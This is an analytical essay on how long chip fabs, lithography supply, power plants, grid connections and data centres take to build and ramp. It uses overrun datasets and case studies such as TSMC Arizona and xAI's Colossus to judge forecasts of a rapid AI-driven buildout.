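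The deepest disagreement is about what causes overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues hold that the root cause is behavioural: planners are too optimistic, or they deliberately understate the cost to win approval. They reject explanations that blame scope changes or complexity. Project managers often say that a building that cost more than planned is also better than the one planned. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* still counts any spending above the approved budget as an overrun. That is a fair definition, but if an owner doubles the size of a fab halfway through, part of the delay comes from building the extra capacity, and a forecaster who counts it all as slow construction will be too pessimistic.

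Later research has not settled the disagreement. In *The C-BA method*, Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues review a related dispute between scholars who blame optimistic planning and others who think underestimating the difficulties sometimes helps, because it gets worthwhile projects started. They conclude that both patterns occur in real projects and that neither dominates. For someone who only wants to correct a promised date, the cause of the error matters less than its usual size, but the cause becomes important when the planners and builders are machines.

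Definitions can change the results as much as the choice of projects can. In the Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), Boston Consulting Group examined 379 completed transport projects, hospitals, schools and prisons in 14 countries. Only about a third of the transport projects finished late. Those projects overran their schedules by 35 percent on average, but the average across all transport projects was 12 percent.

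That looks far better than Flyvbjerg's record, but in this study a project generally counts as late only if it finishes more than six months after the first publicly announced date. A two-year project could take 25 percent longer than promised and still count as on time. The reported averages are consistent only if every project that was not late counts as having no overrun, since a third of 35 percent is about 12 percent. The consultants measured from the earliest public commitment, which should have made the overruns larger, so the choice of baseline can't explain the gap with Flyvbjerg's figures. The grace period and the easier mix of projects probably each explain part of it.

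### Merrow's industrial projects

Factories have more in common with refineries and chemical plants than with roads. *Industrial Megaprojects* (2011), by Edward Merrow, who founded a firm that studies large projects for industrial companies, Independent Project Analysis, draws on more than 300 projects. They cost $2.6 billion on average, according to Automation World's *Industrial Megaprojects* (2011). Merrow's book covers only projects that make something to sell, such as oil, metals or chemicals, and leaves out public works and military programmes. Nearly all the owners wanted to make money, and a delayed plant earns nothing until it starts operating.

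According to the book's foreword, 65 percent of these projects failed to meet their business objectives. The foreword's test covers cost overruns and schedule slips, which it treats as serious if they exceed 25 percent, and whether the plant delivers the promised production. This test is looser than Flyvbjerg's, which may be why a third of the projects pass it.

Merrow's *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects* reports that only 22 percent of oil and gas production projects succeeded, compared with about half of other industrial projects, such as chemical plants and mineral processing. The failed oil and gas projects' schedules slipped by an average of 30 percent during construction. If the successful ones all finished on time, the average for the whole group would be about 23 percent, well below the figures for nuclear plants. *What Have We Learned from Megaprojects?* cites a study by the accounting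 firm EY in which 73 percent of the 242 oil and gas projects with schedule data were running late.

The production figures may be more worrying than the delays for a chip loop or a robot loop. Merrow found that 64 percent of the failed oil and gas projects had serious and lasting production problems in their first two years. A robot factory that opened on time but ran at half its planned output would slow the next round of growth, just as a late opening would.

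Merrow also thinks that pressure to finish quickly ruins more megaprojects than anything else. He describes a company whose chief executive announced a production date for a group of deepwater oil projects. An ambitious vice president then set out to complete them in 70 percent of the industry's average time and at 70 percent of its average cost. The programme ran billions of dollars over budget, and its largest project finished four years late. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and better planners might avoid the shortcuts that caused it. But the case is a reason to expect a project with a much faster schedule than normal to overrun by more than its reference class, partly because a shorter schedule is easier to exceed.

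Merrow's data are the closest match among these sources, but still a loose one. Oil and gas projects involve uncertain reservoirs and often deep water. A fab stands on prepared land but needs far more precise equipment. The results for chemical and mineral plants are therefore a better starting point than the oil and gas figures, and data on fabs are better still.

### Turning a promise into a forecast

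Reference class forecasting corrects a plan by the distribution of overruns in similar past projects. The National Infrastructure Commission sets out three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar finished projects.
2. Work out the distribution of their overruns.
3. Use that distribution to find the most likely outcome for the new project, and the range around it.

Suppose a company promises to open a robot factory in 24 months. Suppose also that the projects in its reference class had a median schedule overrun of 40 percent. The corrected forecast is 24 × 1.40 = 33.6 months, or about 34, and the company has roughly an even chance of finishing by then. An investor who could not tolerate a delay might use a higher percentile of the overruns. If one project in five overran by more than 100 percent, the investor would have to allow 48 months to be 80 percent sure that the factory would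 be open.

Choosing the class of past projects is the hardest step, because projects that seem similar can have different cost risks. Oxford Global Projects (2019) studied nuclear waste stores but had only 22 finished ones, which it compared with 194 nuclear power plants and 31 underground mines. An underground store sounds more like a mine than a power plant, but its cost risk resembled that of nuclear plants, and mines were less risky. The final class for cost had 216 projects, which equals the number of stores and power plants without the mines. Someone forecasting humanoid robot factories would face the same problem, and could test whether car plants or electronics plants had similar overruns before combining them.

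The method also leaves room for bias. Mariani and colleagues list several published criticisms, including a case study in which experts' biased judgement affected which projects they chose. Another study found that when the reference class was not specific enough, reference class forecasting was the worst of the tested methods for setting contingencies.

Supporters answer that past results at least include surprises nobody could have listed in advance. This is an advantage when the next project resembles the old ones, but a smaller one for construction by robots, whose particular failures and gains in speed are not in the record.

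The main mistake is counting the same delay twice. An overrun percentage measures how far projects exceeded their planned durations, so it applies only to a planned duration. A duration taken from finished projects already includes delays from strikes, late equipment and redesigns. If a company's earlier factories took 34 months each, the forecast for another is 34 months. Adding a 40 percent overrun would wrongly raise it to nearly 48.

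Merrow's firm records the two measures separately, and a project can do well on one and badly on the other. Offshore's *Mega-field developments require special tactics, risk management* describes a study that recorded both schedule slip, which compares a project with its plan, and absolute schedule, which compares its duration with that of similar projects.

The same distinction applies to the figures in AI forecasts. Intel's three to five years for a typical fab describes how long fabs take, so it needs no correction for overruns. Micron's 2030 opening for its fab at Clay is a planned date, so it should be adjusted for likely delays. The AI Futures Project's one-year robot buildout is based on shortening the three years Willow Run took, which already include Ford's delays. The assumed speed-up may be far too optimistic, but we can't estimate by how much from the overruns of human planners.

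A list of new plants that includes some still under construction will make building look faster than it is, because the construction times for the unfinished plants are based on the opening dates their owners have announced.

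## How long chip fabs take to build and ramp

New fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to production. VerWey calculated this from an industry database of about 635 fabs, excluding expansions of existing ones. Every fab in the sample had begun production by December 2020, so the average includes no optimistic forecasts of opening dates.

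But it leaves out permits and design beforehand and the ramp afterwards, so new fabs take longer than this to add much to the world's chip supply.

### Fabs built from 1990 to 2020

Average construction times differ less between regions than the debate about American industry might suggest.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
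| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| The Americas, mainly the United States | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

Only six and a half months separate the fastest region from the slowest. No region averaged anything close to one year.

American fabs took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, an increase of 38 percent. The number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s. In China, the number of new fabs rose from 14 to 95 over the same period, and the average time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

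Taiwan's record doesn't clearly support the idea that countries get faster with practice. Its average rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642, while the number of new fabs stayed between 27 and 30 a decade. The American average for the 2010s also comes from only 22 fabs, so a few very slow ones could have raised it a lot.

The averages for the 2010s are probably a little too low everywhere, because the sample excludes fabs that hadn't started production by the end of 2020. A fab that broke ground in early 2018 is included if it took two years to start production, but not if it took three.

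Large fabs took about as long as small ones. VerWey looked separately at fabs able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month, of which China had 32 and the United States none. On average, these fabs took from 655 days in China to 731 in Taiwan. Crews can work on many parts of a large site at once, so a bigger fab needs more workers and equipment but not necessarily more time.

The brief treats high capacity as a sign of advanced technology, but gives no separate times for fabs that make the most advanced chips. Its averages mix fabs from the 1990s with modern ones that use far more complicated processes. AI chips come from modern fabs, so 682 days is more likely to be too short than too long for the fabs that make them.

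VerWey blames permits for part of the American slowdown. A 2017 White House report found that permits under the Clean Air Act could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects, though the Environmental Protection Agency later set a goal of six months. A fab that takes federal money might also need a full environmental review. Such reviews took four and a half years on average across 1,276 impact statements from 2010 to 2018, but these covered federal projects of all kinds. Congress has since exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessments.

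Permits can't explain much of the rise from 665 days to 918, because companies get most of them before construction starts, and VerWey's figures don't include that time. Some permits still matter after construction starts. Intel once obtained a flexible air permit for a fab in Oregon, which let it make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without asking regulators each time. This saved the company hundreds of business days as it raised production.

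### Why Taiwan builds in half the time

Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, published a comparison that includes the time before construction. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports Exyte's figures in months.

| Region | Before construction starts | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
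| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

A fab takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan, a difference of 19 months. Eight of those months come before construction and 11 during it. An American fab would still take almost a year longer even if its permits and early design work took no longer than in Taiwan.

Exyte attributes the slower construction in the United States and Europe partly to working hours, because builders there don't work around the clock as those in Taiwan do. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive quoted by Semiconductor Digest, also points to experience. He says Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details that a western crew would need, because the builders "do it every day". He also praises Taiwan's supply chain.

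Blaschitz estimates that building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour and involves 5,600 miles of cabling and about 2,000 production tools, each with around 50 connections to pipes, power and other services. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, finishing in 24 months would take 7,500 to 10,000 full-time workers. Finishing in 13 months would take roughly 14,000 to 18,000, unless workers got more done per hour. Taiwan seems to achieve the faster schedule through both longer site hours and more productive crews.

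Exyte gives 13 months for construction in Taiwan, while VerWey gives 642 days, or 21 months, for the 2010s. Much of the difference is probably because Exyte stops counting when a fab can start making wafers, while VerWey stops when the fab is in production. Exyte's figures are also typical values from a builder's presentation, not averages of a published sample. They are useful for comparing project stages across countries, but VerWey's data are the better guide to when a fab will start production.

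### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona site shows how the schedule of a modern fab changes along the way.

| Arizona fab | Construction began | Promised start of production | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | Early 2024, later the first half of 2025 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | By December 2022 | 2026, later 2028 | Tools going in; volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
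| Third | 2025 | By the end of the decade | Tools due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | No date | Before production |
| Fifth | December 2026 | No date | Just started |

Crews finished the structure of TSMC's first Arizona fab in July 2022, 15 months after they began, and the first tools arrived that December, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*. Volume production began about two years later. Reaching that stage took around three and a half years from the start of construction, whereas TSMC normally takes two years to build and equip a fab in Asia, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*.

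Whether the first fab was late depends on which schedule it is measured against. TechPowerUp reported that labour shortages during the pandemic would push the start of production from the first quarter of 2024 into the second half of that year. The fab was more than six months late against the first-quarter target. But TSMC beat a later schedule from NIST, the US government's standards institute, which gave the first half of 2025 for high-volume production.

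The second fab's delay had little to do with construction. In December 2022, TSMC announced that it had started building and would begin production in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). About a year later it said the opening would slip by a year or two, and the official date became 2028. *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility* (TechPowerUp) reports that the building was going up but TSMC had not decided which technology to put in it.

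The Arizona Technology Council reported that crews completed the building in April 2025, but TSMC didn't plan to move in equipment until the second half of 2026. That schedule left well over a year between the two steps, and faster construction would only have lengthened the gap.

Then demand for AI chips soared. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that TSMC had brought production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because its American customers wanted chips sooner. 张 reported in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's earnings call, that by October the company was aiming for the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of that plan. The fab is now on course to open before 2028, but still about a year later than planned in 2022.

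A forecaster can often distinguish delays caused by weak demand or indecision from delays in construction. A finished building that sits empty suggests that the owner chose the delay, as does a target date that moves earlier as soon as customers place orders. Micron's fab at Clay is a mixed case, because labour was short there but Micron was also prioritising its Idaho plant. The distinction matters for AI forecasts because strong demand for chips would remove the delays that owners choose, but not necessarily those in construction.

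The dates for TSMC's later Arizona fabs are weak evidence of how fast anyone could build them. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the schedule would mostly depend on the market and on customers' demand, though he added that the company was trying to move as fast as possible.

TSMC plans to go much faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. If TSMC meets that date, the fab will show what an experienced builder can do under strong demand. It would be a poor model for a newcomer, because TSMC already runs a cluster of fabs in Tainan. Some of the preparation may also have come before the announcement. In April 2026 Wei gave the first half of 2027 as the date for a different Tainan fab. That was at most 14 months away,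 and some of the work had surely been done already.

### The queue for lithography machines

A finished fab can't make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a wafer. ASML is the only company that sells them. It depends on specialised suppliers, including Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, so it can't raise output much unless they do too.

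ASML is already short of capacity. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise production capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. In October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the planned supply for both years would not fully meet demand. *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (Xinhua, 2026) also reports that some customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026.

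At 30 percent a year, ASML's output would double in a little over two and a half years. The number of machines at work in fabs could take longer to double, because each year's production adds only a fraction to those already installed. Suppose that the installed machines equal five years of ASML's present output. If output grew by 30 percent a year, the company would ship this much over the next three years, measured in years of present output:

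1.3 + 1.69 + 2.2 = 5.2

Doubling the number of machines in use would therefore take about three years, even if none wore out. Anyone who forecasts that the world's advanced chip capacity will double in one year has to explain where the machines would come from.

Chipmakers can increase output without waiting for new fabs by getting more from the machines they have. TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips, and it is raising the number of wafers each fab produces. (These names refer to generations of chip technology and no longer to physical sizes.) Conversion adds 3-nanometre capacity quickly but reduces capacity for 5-nanometre chips.

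TSMC seems less worried than ASML's comments might suggest. In July 2026 its finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, because it plans capacity with its suppliers well in advance. By October he described equipment supply as tight, but he still relied on the same early planning. Both companies can be right, because TSMC is a huge established customer that placed its orders long ago, and a shortage is more likely to hurt smaller chipmakers and new entrants.

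A long wait for machines delays a fab only if they arrive after the building is ready. If construction takes two years and the owner orders the machines at the start, a two-year wait causes no delay. A three-year wait would leave the building empty for a year, and faster construction would not get chips made any sooner. A company that decided in late 2026 to build a large new fab might well be in that position.

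### Getting a new fab to make good chips

Fabs need a long ramp because chips pass through so many steps. Modern manufacturing involves more than 1,000 of them, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, which cites a report by the newspaper Nikkei. Suppose that there are exactly 1,000 steps and that each one leaves a chip intact 99.9 percent of the time. The yield is then

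0.999^1000 = 0.37

so almost two-thirds of the chips fail. If engineers improve each step to 99.99 percent, the yield rises to 90 percent. The improvement in any one step is tiny and hard to detect, but without it the fab would throw away most of its output.

Large chips suffer most. In a common simple model, defects land at random on the wafer and a single defect ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−A × D)

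Here A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose a new production line starts with 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A small phone chip of one square centimetre would have a yield of 61 percent, but an AI processor of eight square centimetres would have a yield of only 2 percent. When the line improves to 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yields rise to 90 and 45 percent. Chipmakers can improve on these yields by switching off faulty parts of a large chip and selling the rest, or by joining several smaller chips together. Still, a fab with a defect rate low enough for phone chips may not yet be ready to make large AI processors.

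Engineers find the causes of defects by running real wafers, measuring them and adjusting the machines. They can check some steps within hours or days, but a fault in an early step may only show up when the finished chip fails an electrical test. If a wafer takes three months to pass through the fab, the full effect of a change made in January shows up in finished chips in April. Engineers can test many changes at the same time on different wafers, but if each trial depends on the final results of the one before, they can complete only four a year.

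According to Nikkei, qualifying the production lines and raising output can take up to a year after the tools are in place, and longer for more advanced chips. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about two years from the arrival of the first tools to volume production. That included installing the tools but not developing a new process, because TSMC was copying one that already worked in its Taiwanese fabs. The City of Phoenix says the fab's yields are now comparable to those in Taiwan. For the second fab, TSMC plans to take less than a year from the start of equipment installation, in the second half of 2026, to volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Meeting that schedule would suggest that much of the first fab's delay came from building in a new country.

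Fabs also take time to reach full production after volume production begins. TSMC's newest process, N2, entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025. N2 accounted for 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. That growth is very fast, but it starts from a small base and comes from fabs that were under construction long before.

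In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to ramp it up, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk, so he had reason to stress the difficulty, but his figures fit the other evidence fairly well. In July he said that developing a new process, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. The shorter figures are enough for forecasts that assume only more of today's chips, but the five-to-seven-year figure applies to forecasts that depend on a new generation of chips made in new fabs, unless much of the development has already happened.

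Ramping also takes longer because each customer has to qualify its own designs on a new production line, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) points out. The finished chips then need packaging, which connects them to one another and to memory. Wei said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and TSMC only began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant that year. Doubling wafer output would not double the supply of AI processors if packaging capacity stayed the same.

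### Durations for a forecast

These are reasonable figures for a large new fab making advanced chips with a process that already works elsewhere. They are judgements based on the evidence above, because VerWey gives averages but not how much individual fabs varied.

| Case | Before construction | Construction start to first production | First production to full volume | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
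| Fast | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Typical | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months | 5 years |
| Slow | 3 years | 4.5 years | 2 years | 9.5 years |

The fast case assumes an experienced builder in East Asia with a prepared site and machines on order. It allows 18 months for construction, which is slightly less than the Japanese average but more than the 13 months Exyte gives for Taiwan, a figure that stops before production starts. Some fabs have probably been built faster. The typical case uses the middle of Wei's range, which matches the American average for the 2010s. The slow case uses Micron's current schedule for its fab at Clay, and the fab could take longer.

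The fast and typical figures need no correction for overruns because they already include ordinary delays. None of the three cases includes extra time for a long wait for ASML's machines. If the machines would arrive after the building is ready, the forecaster should start from their delivery date and add the time to install and qualify them.

In the earlier example of a forecast, the world's wafer output doubles within 24 months of an AI that can do any remote job. At the speeds above, if companies started planning new fabs on the day that AI arrived, even the fast ones would only begin production at the end of the 24 months. Nearly all the extra wafers would have to come from existing fabs and those already under construction, of which TSMC alone has nearly 20, counting packaging plants. If AI halved the length of every stage in the fast case, new fabs would start production after a year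 and reach full volume after 18 months. Fabs could then be built in time to meet the forecast, but ASML and the other toolmakers would have to expand far faster than they now plan.

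## How long power plants, grid connections and data centres take

Chips need a data centre and electricity. Companies usually build a data centre in one to two years, less than most new fabs take. Power can take much longer. Binder finds that energy is the slowest sector of the economy to double, but the wait for power varies greatly with the kind of power plant and how the data centre gets its connection.

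### Power plants against their schedules

*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) compares six kinds of energy project for a Canadian public inquiry into a hydroelectric dam.

| Project type | Projects | Share that finished late | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 191 | 93% | 65% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 249 | 80% | 42% |
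| Coal, gas, oil and diesel | 124 | 76% | 36% |
| Wind | 53 | 64% | 22% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 12% | 8% |
| Solar | 39 | 22% | 0% |

Delays varied widely around some of these averages. Only about one transmission line in eight finished late. If the others finished exactly on time, the late ones must have taken about two-thirds longer than planned for the average overrun to be 8 percent. Half the dams overran by more than 27 percent, and the most delayed took five times as long as its builders had promised.

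Large dams take years to build even without overruns. The 245 dams in an earlier study by Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), *Should we build more large dams?*, took 8.6 years on average, not counting the feasibility studies and political negotiations beforehand. Planners' estimates did not improve over the seven decades studied. Overruns averaged 83 percent in South Asia and 27 percent in North America.

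Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher at Boston University, has led the other large effort to collect such data. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014), in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, examined 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. Sovacool and Hanee Ryu published a larger study in 2025, with 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The average project in it finished almost two years late, according to the university's announcement, written by Hurley. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) gives the delays by technology: 35 months for nuclear plants, 27 for hydroelectric plants and 11 for geothermal plants. Solar farms and transmission lines were about a month late if they were late at all. (The same article reports that projects take 40 percent longer than planned, but Hurley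 gives 40 percent as the average cost overrun, so the article probably mixed up the two.)

Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* reports average schedule overruns from the same study of 64 percent for nuclear plants and 59 percent for geothermal ones. But the average nuclear delay was two years longer, because the nuclear plants' planned schedules were about three times as long. Forecasts of when electricity will arrive therefore need the delay in months as well as the percentage.

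*Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems* (Greig, Techau and colleagues, 2025) provides a third dataset, covering 401 clean energy and industrial projects. They overran their schedules by 51 percent on average, or 39 percent without the nuclear plants. Solar projects again came closest to plan, and plants that use electricity to make hydrogen from water had the worst delays. Like Flyvbjerg's database, the sample leaves out abandoned projects.

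The three datasets agree closely on which technologies run late. This is reassuring, but the datasets are not independent, because Budzier worked on both the dam report and the Greig study, and the datasets probably share many projects.

### Why solar farms keep to schedule

Crews build a solar farm from identical, factory-made panels by repeating a few simple jobs. Greig and colleagues attribute solar's record to this modular equipment, standardised design and a "manufacturing-type approach" to work on site. Falling panel prices also helped solar stay on budget, but they can't explain why it stayed on schedule.

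Repetition lets a crew learn within a single project. If the first hundred frames go up slowly, the crew can find a better method and use it on the next ten thousand. Flyvbjerg, in Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, attributes this to people being "very bad at getting things right the first time". Reactor builders do many large jobs only once or twice, so most of what they learn can help only on a later reactor.

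Modules also shorten the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Crews can work on all parts of a solar farm at once, but in a reactor they have to build the walls before they can install the pipes those walls hold, and install the pipes before they can test the cooling system. A one-month delay anywhere on that chain delays the whole plant by a month.

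Part of a solar farm can start generating power before the rest is ready, while a reactor can't generate any until all its essential systems work.

Battery plants should have overruns similar to those of solar plants, because a battery plant consists largely of factory-made containers full of identical cells. This is an inference from the design, since neither Flyvbjerg and Budzier's table nor Sovacool and Ryu's categories include batteries. Gas plants fall between solar plants and plants built mostly on site. A gas plant's turbine comes from a factory, but the crew has to build foundations, pipework, and fuel and power connections to suit the site.

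Builders can do some of that work indoors. In the Power Magazine article, a manager at the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell says its workshop built 18 pipe-rack sections for a liquefied gas project, complete with insulation and cable trays, which saved weeks of work on site. The firm sells this service, so the example is favourable, but saving weeks on one part of a plant is believable.

Solar farms might also finish on time because they are small. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* gives the average sizes in Sovacool's 2014 data as 39 megawatts for solar, 987 for nuclear and 1,865 for hydroelectric dams. A large AI data centre can use more than 1,000 megawatts, so powering one with solar would take a project far bigger than those in the data, especially since panels produce nothing at night. But larger solar and wind projects in that study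 had smaller cost overruns. If schedules follow the same pattern, a very large solar farm would still be fairly likely to finish on time.

Solar projects may not stay this close to schedule. Greig and colleagues cite a study of more than ten thousand renewable energy projects in which timelines lengthened this century. They also interviewed 20 senior energy executives and concluded that a rush to claim time-limited subsidies could lead to worse estimates and more delays. An AI boom would create a similar rush to build.

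*The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), says developers can usually plan and build large solar and wind projects in less than four years, and sometimes in less than two. Reactors have taken an average of seven years to build since 2000, not counting planning. The longest high-voltage lines can take over a decade to develop, but they finish close to schedule once construction is under way.

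### The same reactor in different hands

The seven reactors in the World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance* took between five and 17 years to build, measured from the start of construction to grid connection. The fastest and slowest joined their countries' grids within a month of each other in late 2024.

| Reactor | Country | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou 1 | China | 61 |
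| Shidaowan Guohe One 1 | China | 64 (start estimated from satellite images) |
| Fangchenggang 4 | China | 87 |
| Barakah 4 | United Arab Emirates | 103 |
| Vogtle 4 | United States | 123 |
| Kakrapar 4 | India | 158 |
| Flamanville 3 | France | 204 |

The IEA puts Flamanville 3's delay at 12 years, so the original schedule allowed about five. Zhangzhou 1 took almost exactly that long, which suggests the French plan was not impossible. EDF, the plant's owner, reported in *Strong operational performance, positive cash flow, reducing net financial debt* that Flamanville 3 needed about another year after grid connection to reach full power.

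The IEA gives two main reasons for the delays at Flamanville and at similar plants in Finland and England. All three use a new design, the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), which nobody had built in series. None of the countries had built a reactor for 10 to 20 years, so they had to rebuild their supply chains and skills at the same time.

China's first EPR, at Taishan, helps to separate these causes. It took about eight and a half years from first concrete to grid connection. That is three and a half years longer than Zhangzhou 1, which uses a design China has built repeatedly, but only half as long as Flamanville 3. By this rough comparison, the unfamiliar design accounts for less than a third of the 12-year gap between Zhangzhou and Flamanville, and the setting accounts for the rest. One reactor of each kind is thin evidence, but the setting probably does matter more than the design.

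Reactor construction times depend on much more than regulation. According to a US government analysis reported in The Tribune's *China's nuclear generation capacity increased by 87 in a decade*, China builds reactors in batches of six to ten and makes most of the main components at home. Workers and suppliers who finish one reactor can go straight to the next. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) attributes China's speed to the same practice of building standard designs in series. Zhangzhou 2, connected in 2025, took 62 months, about as long as its twin.

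Experience does not guarantee fast construction, though. South Korea built most of its reactors in four to six years, but the last three took ten years each, according to the IEA. Korean companies also built the United Arab Emirates' first nuclear plant, Barakah, and finished its fourth unit in under nine years, faster than their recent reactors at home.

The IEA blames delays at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia partly on workforce management and a change of main contractor after construction had begun. At Hinkley Point C in England, construction of the first reactor began in December 2018, and World Nuclear News' *EDF highlights Hinkley Point C's positive impacts* gives the original target as the end of 2025. The reactor will now start in 2030 at the earliest, which extends the planned seven years to at least 11. In IET's *Hinkley Point C faces further delays as costs continue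 to mount*, EDF blames the slow installation of pipes, cables and other equipment.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) also attributes most of the delay in its model to labour problems like Hinkley's. It compares a well-run American reactor project that takes 72 months with a more typical one that takes 98. Rework and low productivity account for 16.6 of the 26 extra months. The paper assumes that supply chains cause the other 9.4, because its model includes no other causes, so the split is only a rough indication of how much time better workers could save.

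Industry-wide average construction times depend heavily on which countries are finishing reactors. The IEA's seven-year average covers the period since 2000, while Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* gives 9.4 years for 2013 to 2022. In Power Technology's *WNE IEA head Fatih Birol backs nuclear*, Birol says that reactors in most countries finish eight years late on average. That figure fits recent European projects much better than the 35-month average delay in Sovacool and Ryu's data, but it can't apply to China, where a typical reactor takes less than eight years in total.

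Even the fastest reactors in the table took five years. An AI-run industry that wanted nuclear power within two years would have to build at least two and a half times as fast as China does. It would more likely choose solar, batteries or gas, so slow reactor construction is a weak argument against a rapid buildout unless those alternatives run short.

### Waiting for the grid, and for turbines

Solar's good record leaves out the years developers often spend trying to get a grid connection before the decision to build, because Flyvbjerg and Budzier start counting at that decision. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Power Magazine, American projects in the queue total about 2,300 gigawatts, almost double the country's installed capacity. Solar and wind projects wait five years or more, up from two in 2008.

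During that time, the grid operator studies which lines and substations it would have to strengthen and how much the developer should pay. Developers often drop out when they learn the cost, and the operator may then have to redo its calculations for the projects behind them in the queue. Many of the 2,300 gigawatts will never be built, so the total is a poor guide to future supply. The length of the wait is more useful, but the laboratory usually measures it from the connection request until the plant operates, so adding construction time to those five years would count it twice.

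Strengthening the grid is slow too. American companies completed 322 miles of the highest-capacity lines in 2024, according to Power Magazine, while the Department of Energy wanted 5,000 miles a year. At that pace, building one year's target would take more than 15 years. Opponents also sue over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that complete a federal environmental review, and these cases add 4.2 years on average. The government wins 80 percent of them, so most suits delay projects without stopping them.

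A data centre also has to wait for a connection, because the utility must check that the local grid can supply it. *Optimism could kill the data center boom*, a 2025 Fierce Network article, cites an estimate by the property company CBRE that power constraints take two to six years to resolve. Six years is about three times as long as it takes to build a data centre.

Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but can mean waiting for equipment instead. By 2025, buyers of large gas turbines and large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, commonly faced waits of several years. Most of that time passed before production of their order began. For example, if a manufacturer makes 50 turbines a year and has orders for 200, a new customer waits four years, even if each turbine takes only one year to make. Doubling the manufacturer's output would cut the wait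 to two years with no change in the time needed to build each turbine.

A rich company can get around a queue like this by paying another customer for its place in line, and have its turbine next year. The other customer then waits longer, and the number of turbines in the world stays the same. Such deals can support a forecast that one AI company will quickly power a huge data centre. But anyone who forecasts that the world's computing power will double every year has to explain how turbine makers will expand or what will replace their turbines.

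Smaller engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries are possible replacements. They cost more or need more land, but their makers don't all depend on the same few factories. Chipmakers, by contrast, can buy lithography machines only from ASML.

### Colossus and the ordinary data centre

Data centres are the quickest to build of the large facilities in the chip loop. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI gave typical lead times of one to two years for a data centre big enough to train a leading model. It described one exception, Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company xAI completed in 122 days.

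xAI moved into a vacant former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis that already had walls, a roof and some grid power. It brought in mobile gas turbines to supply the rest of the electricity without waiting for the utility. Epoch AI reports that large chip orders usually took tens of weeks to arrive, and 122 days is about 17 weeks, so xAI may well have ordered some of its chips before the 122 days began.

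Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can fit out a large building with computers in four months, but much weaker evidence about how long it takes to build everything from scratch. The method also depends on empty factories near strong power lines and mobile turbines for hire, and a country has a limited number of both. Companies that copied xAI early would find them easily, but later ones would have to build their own.

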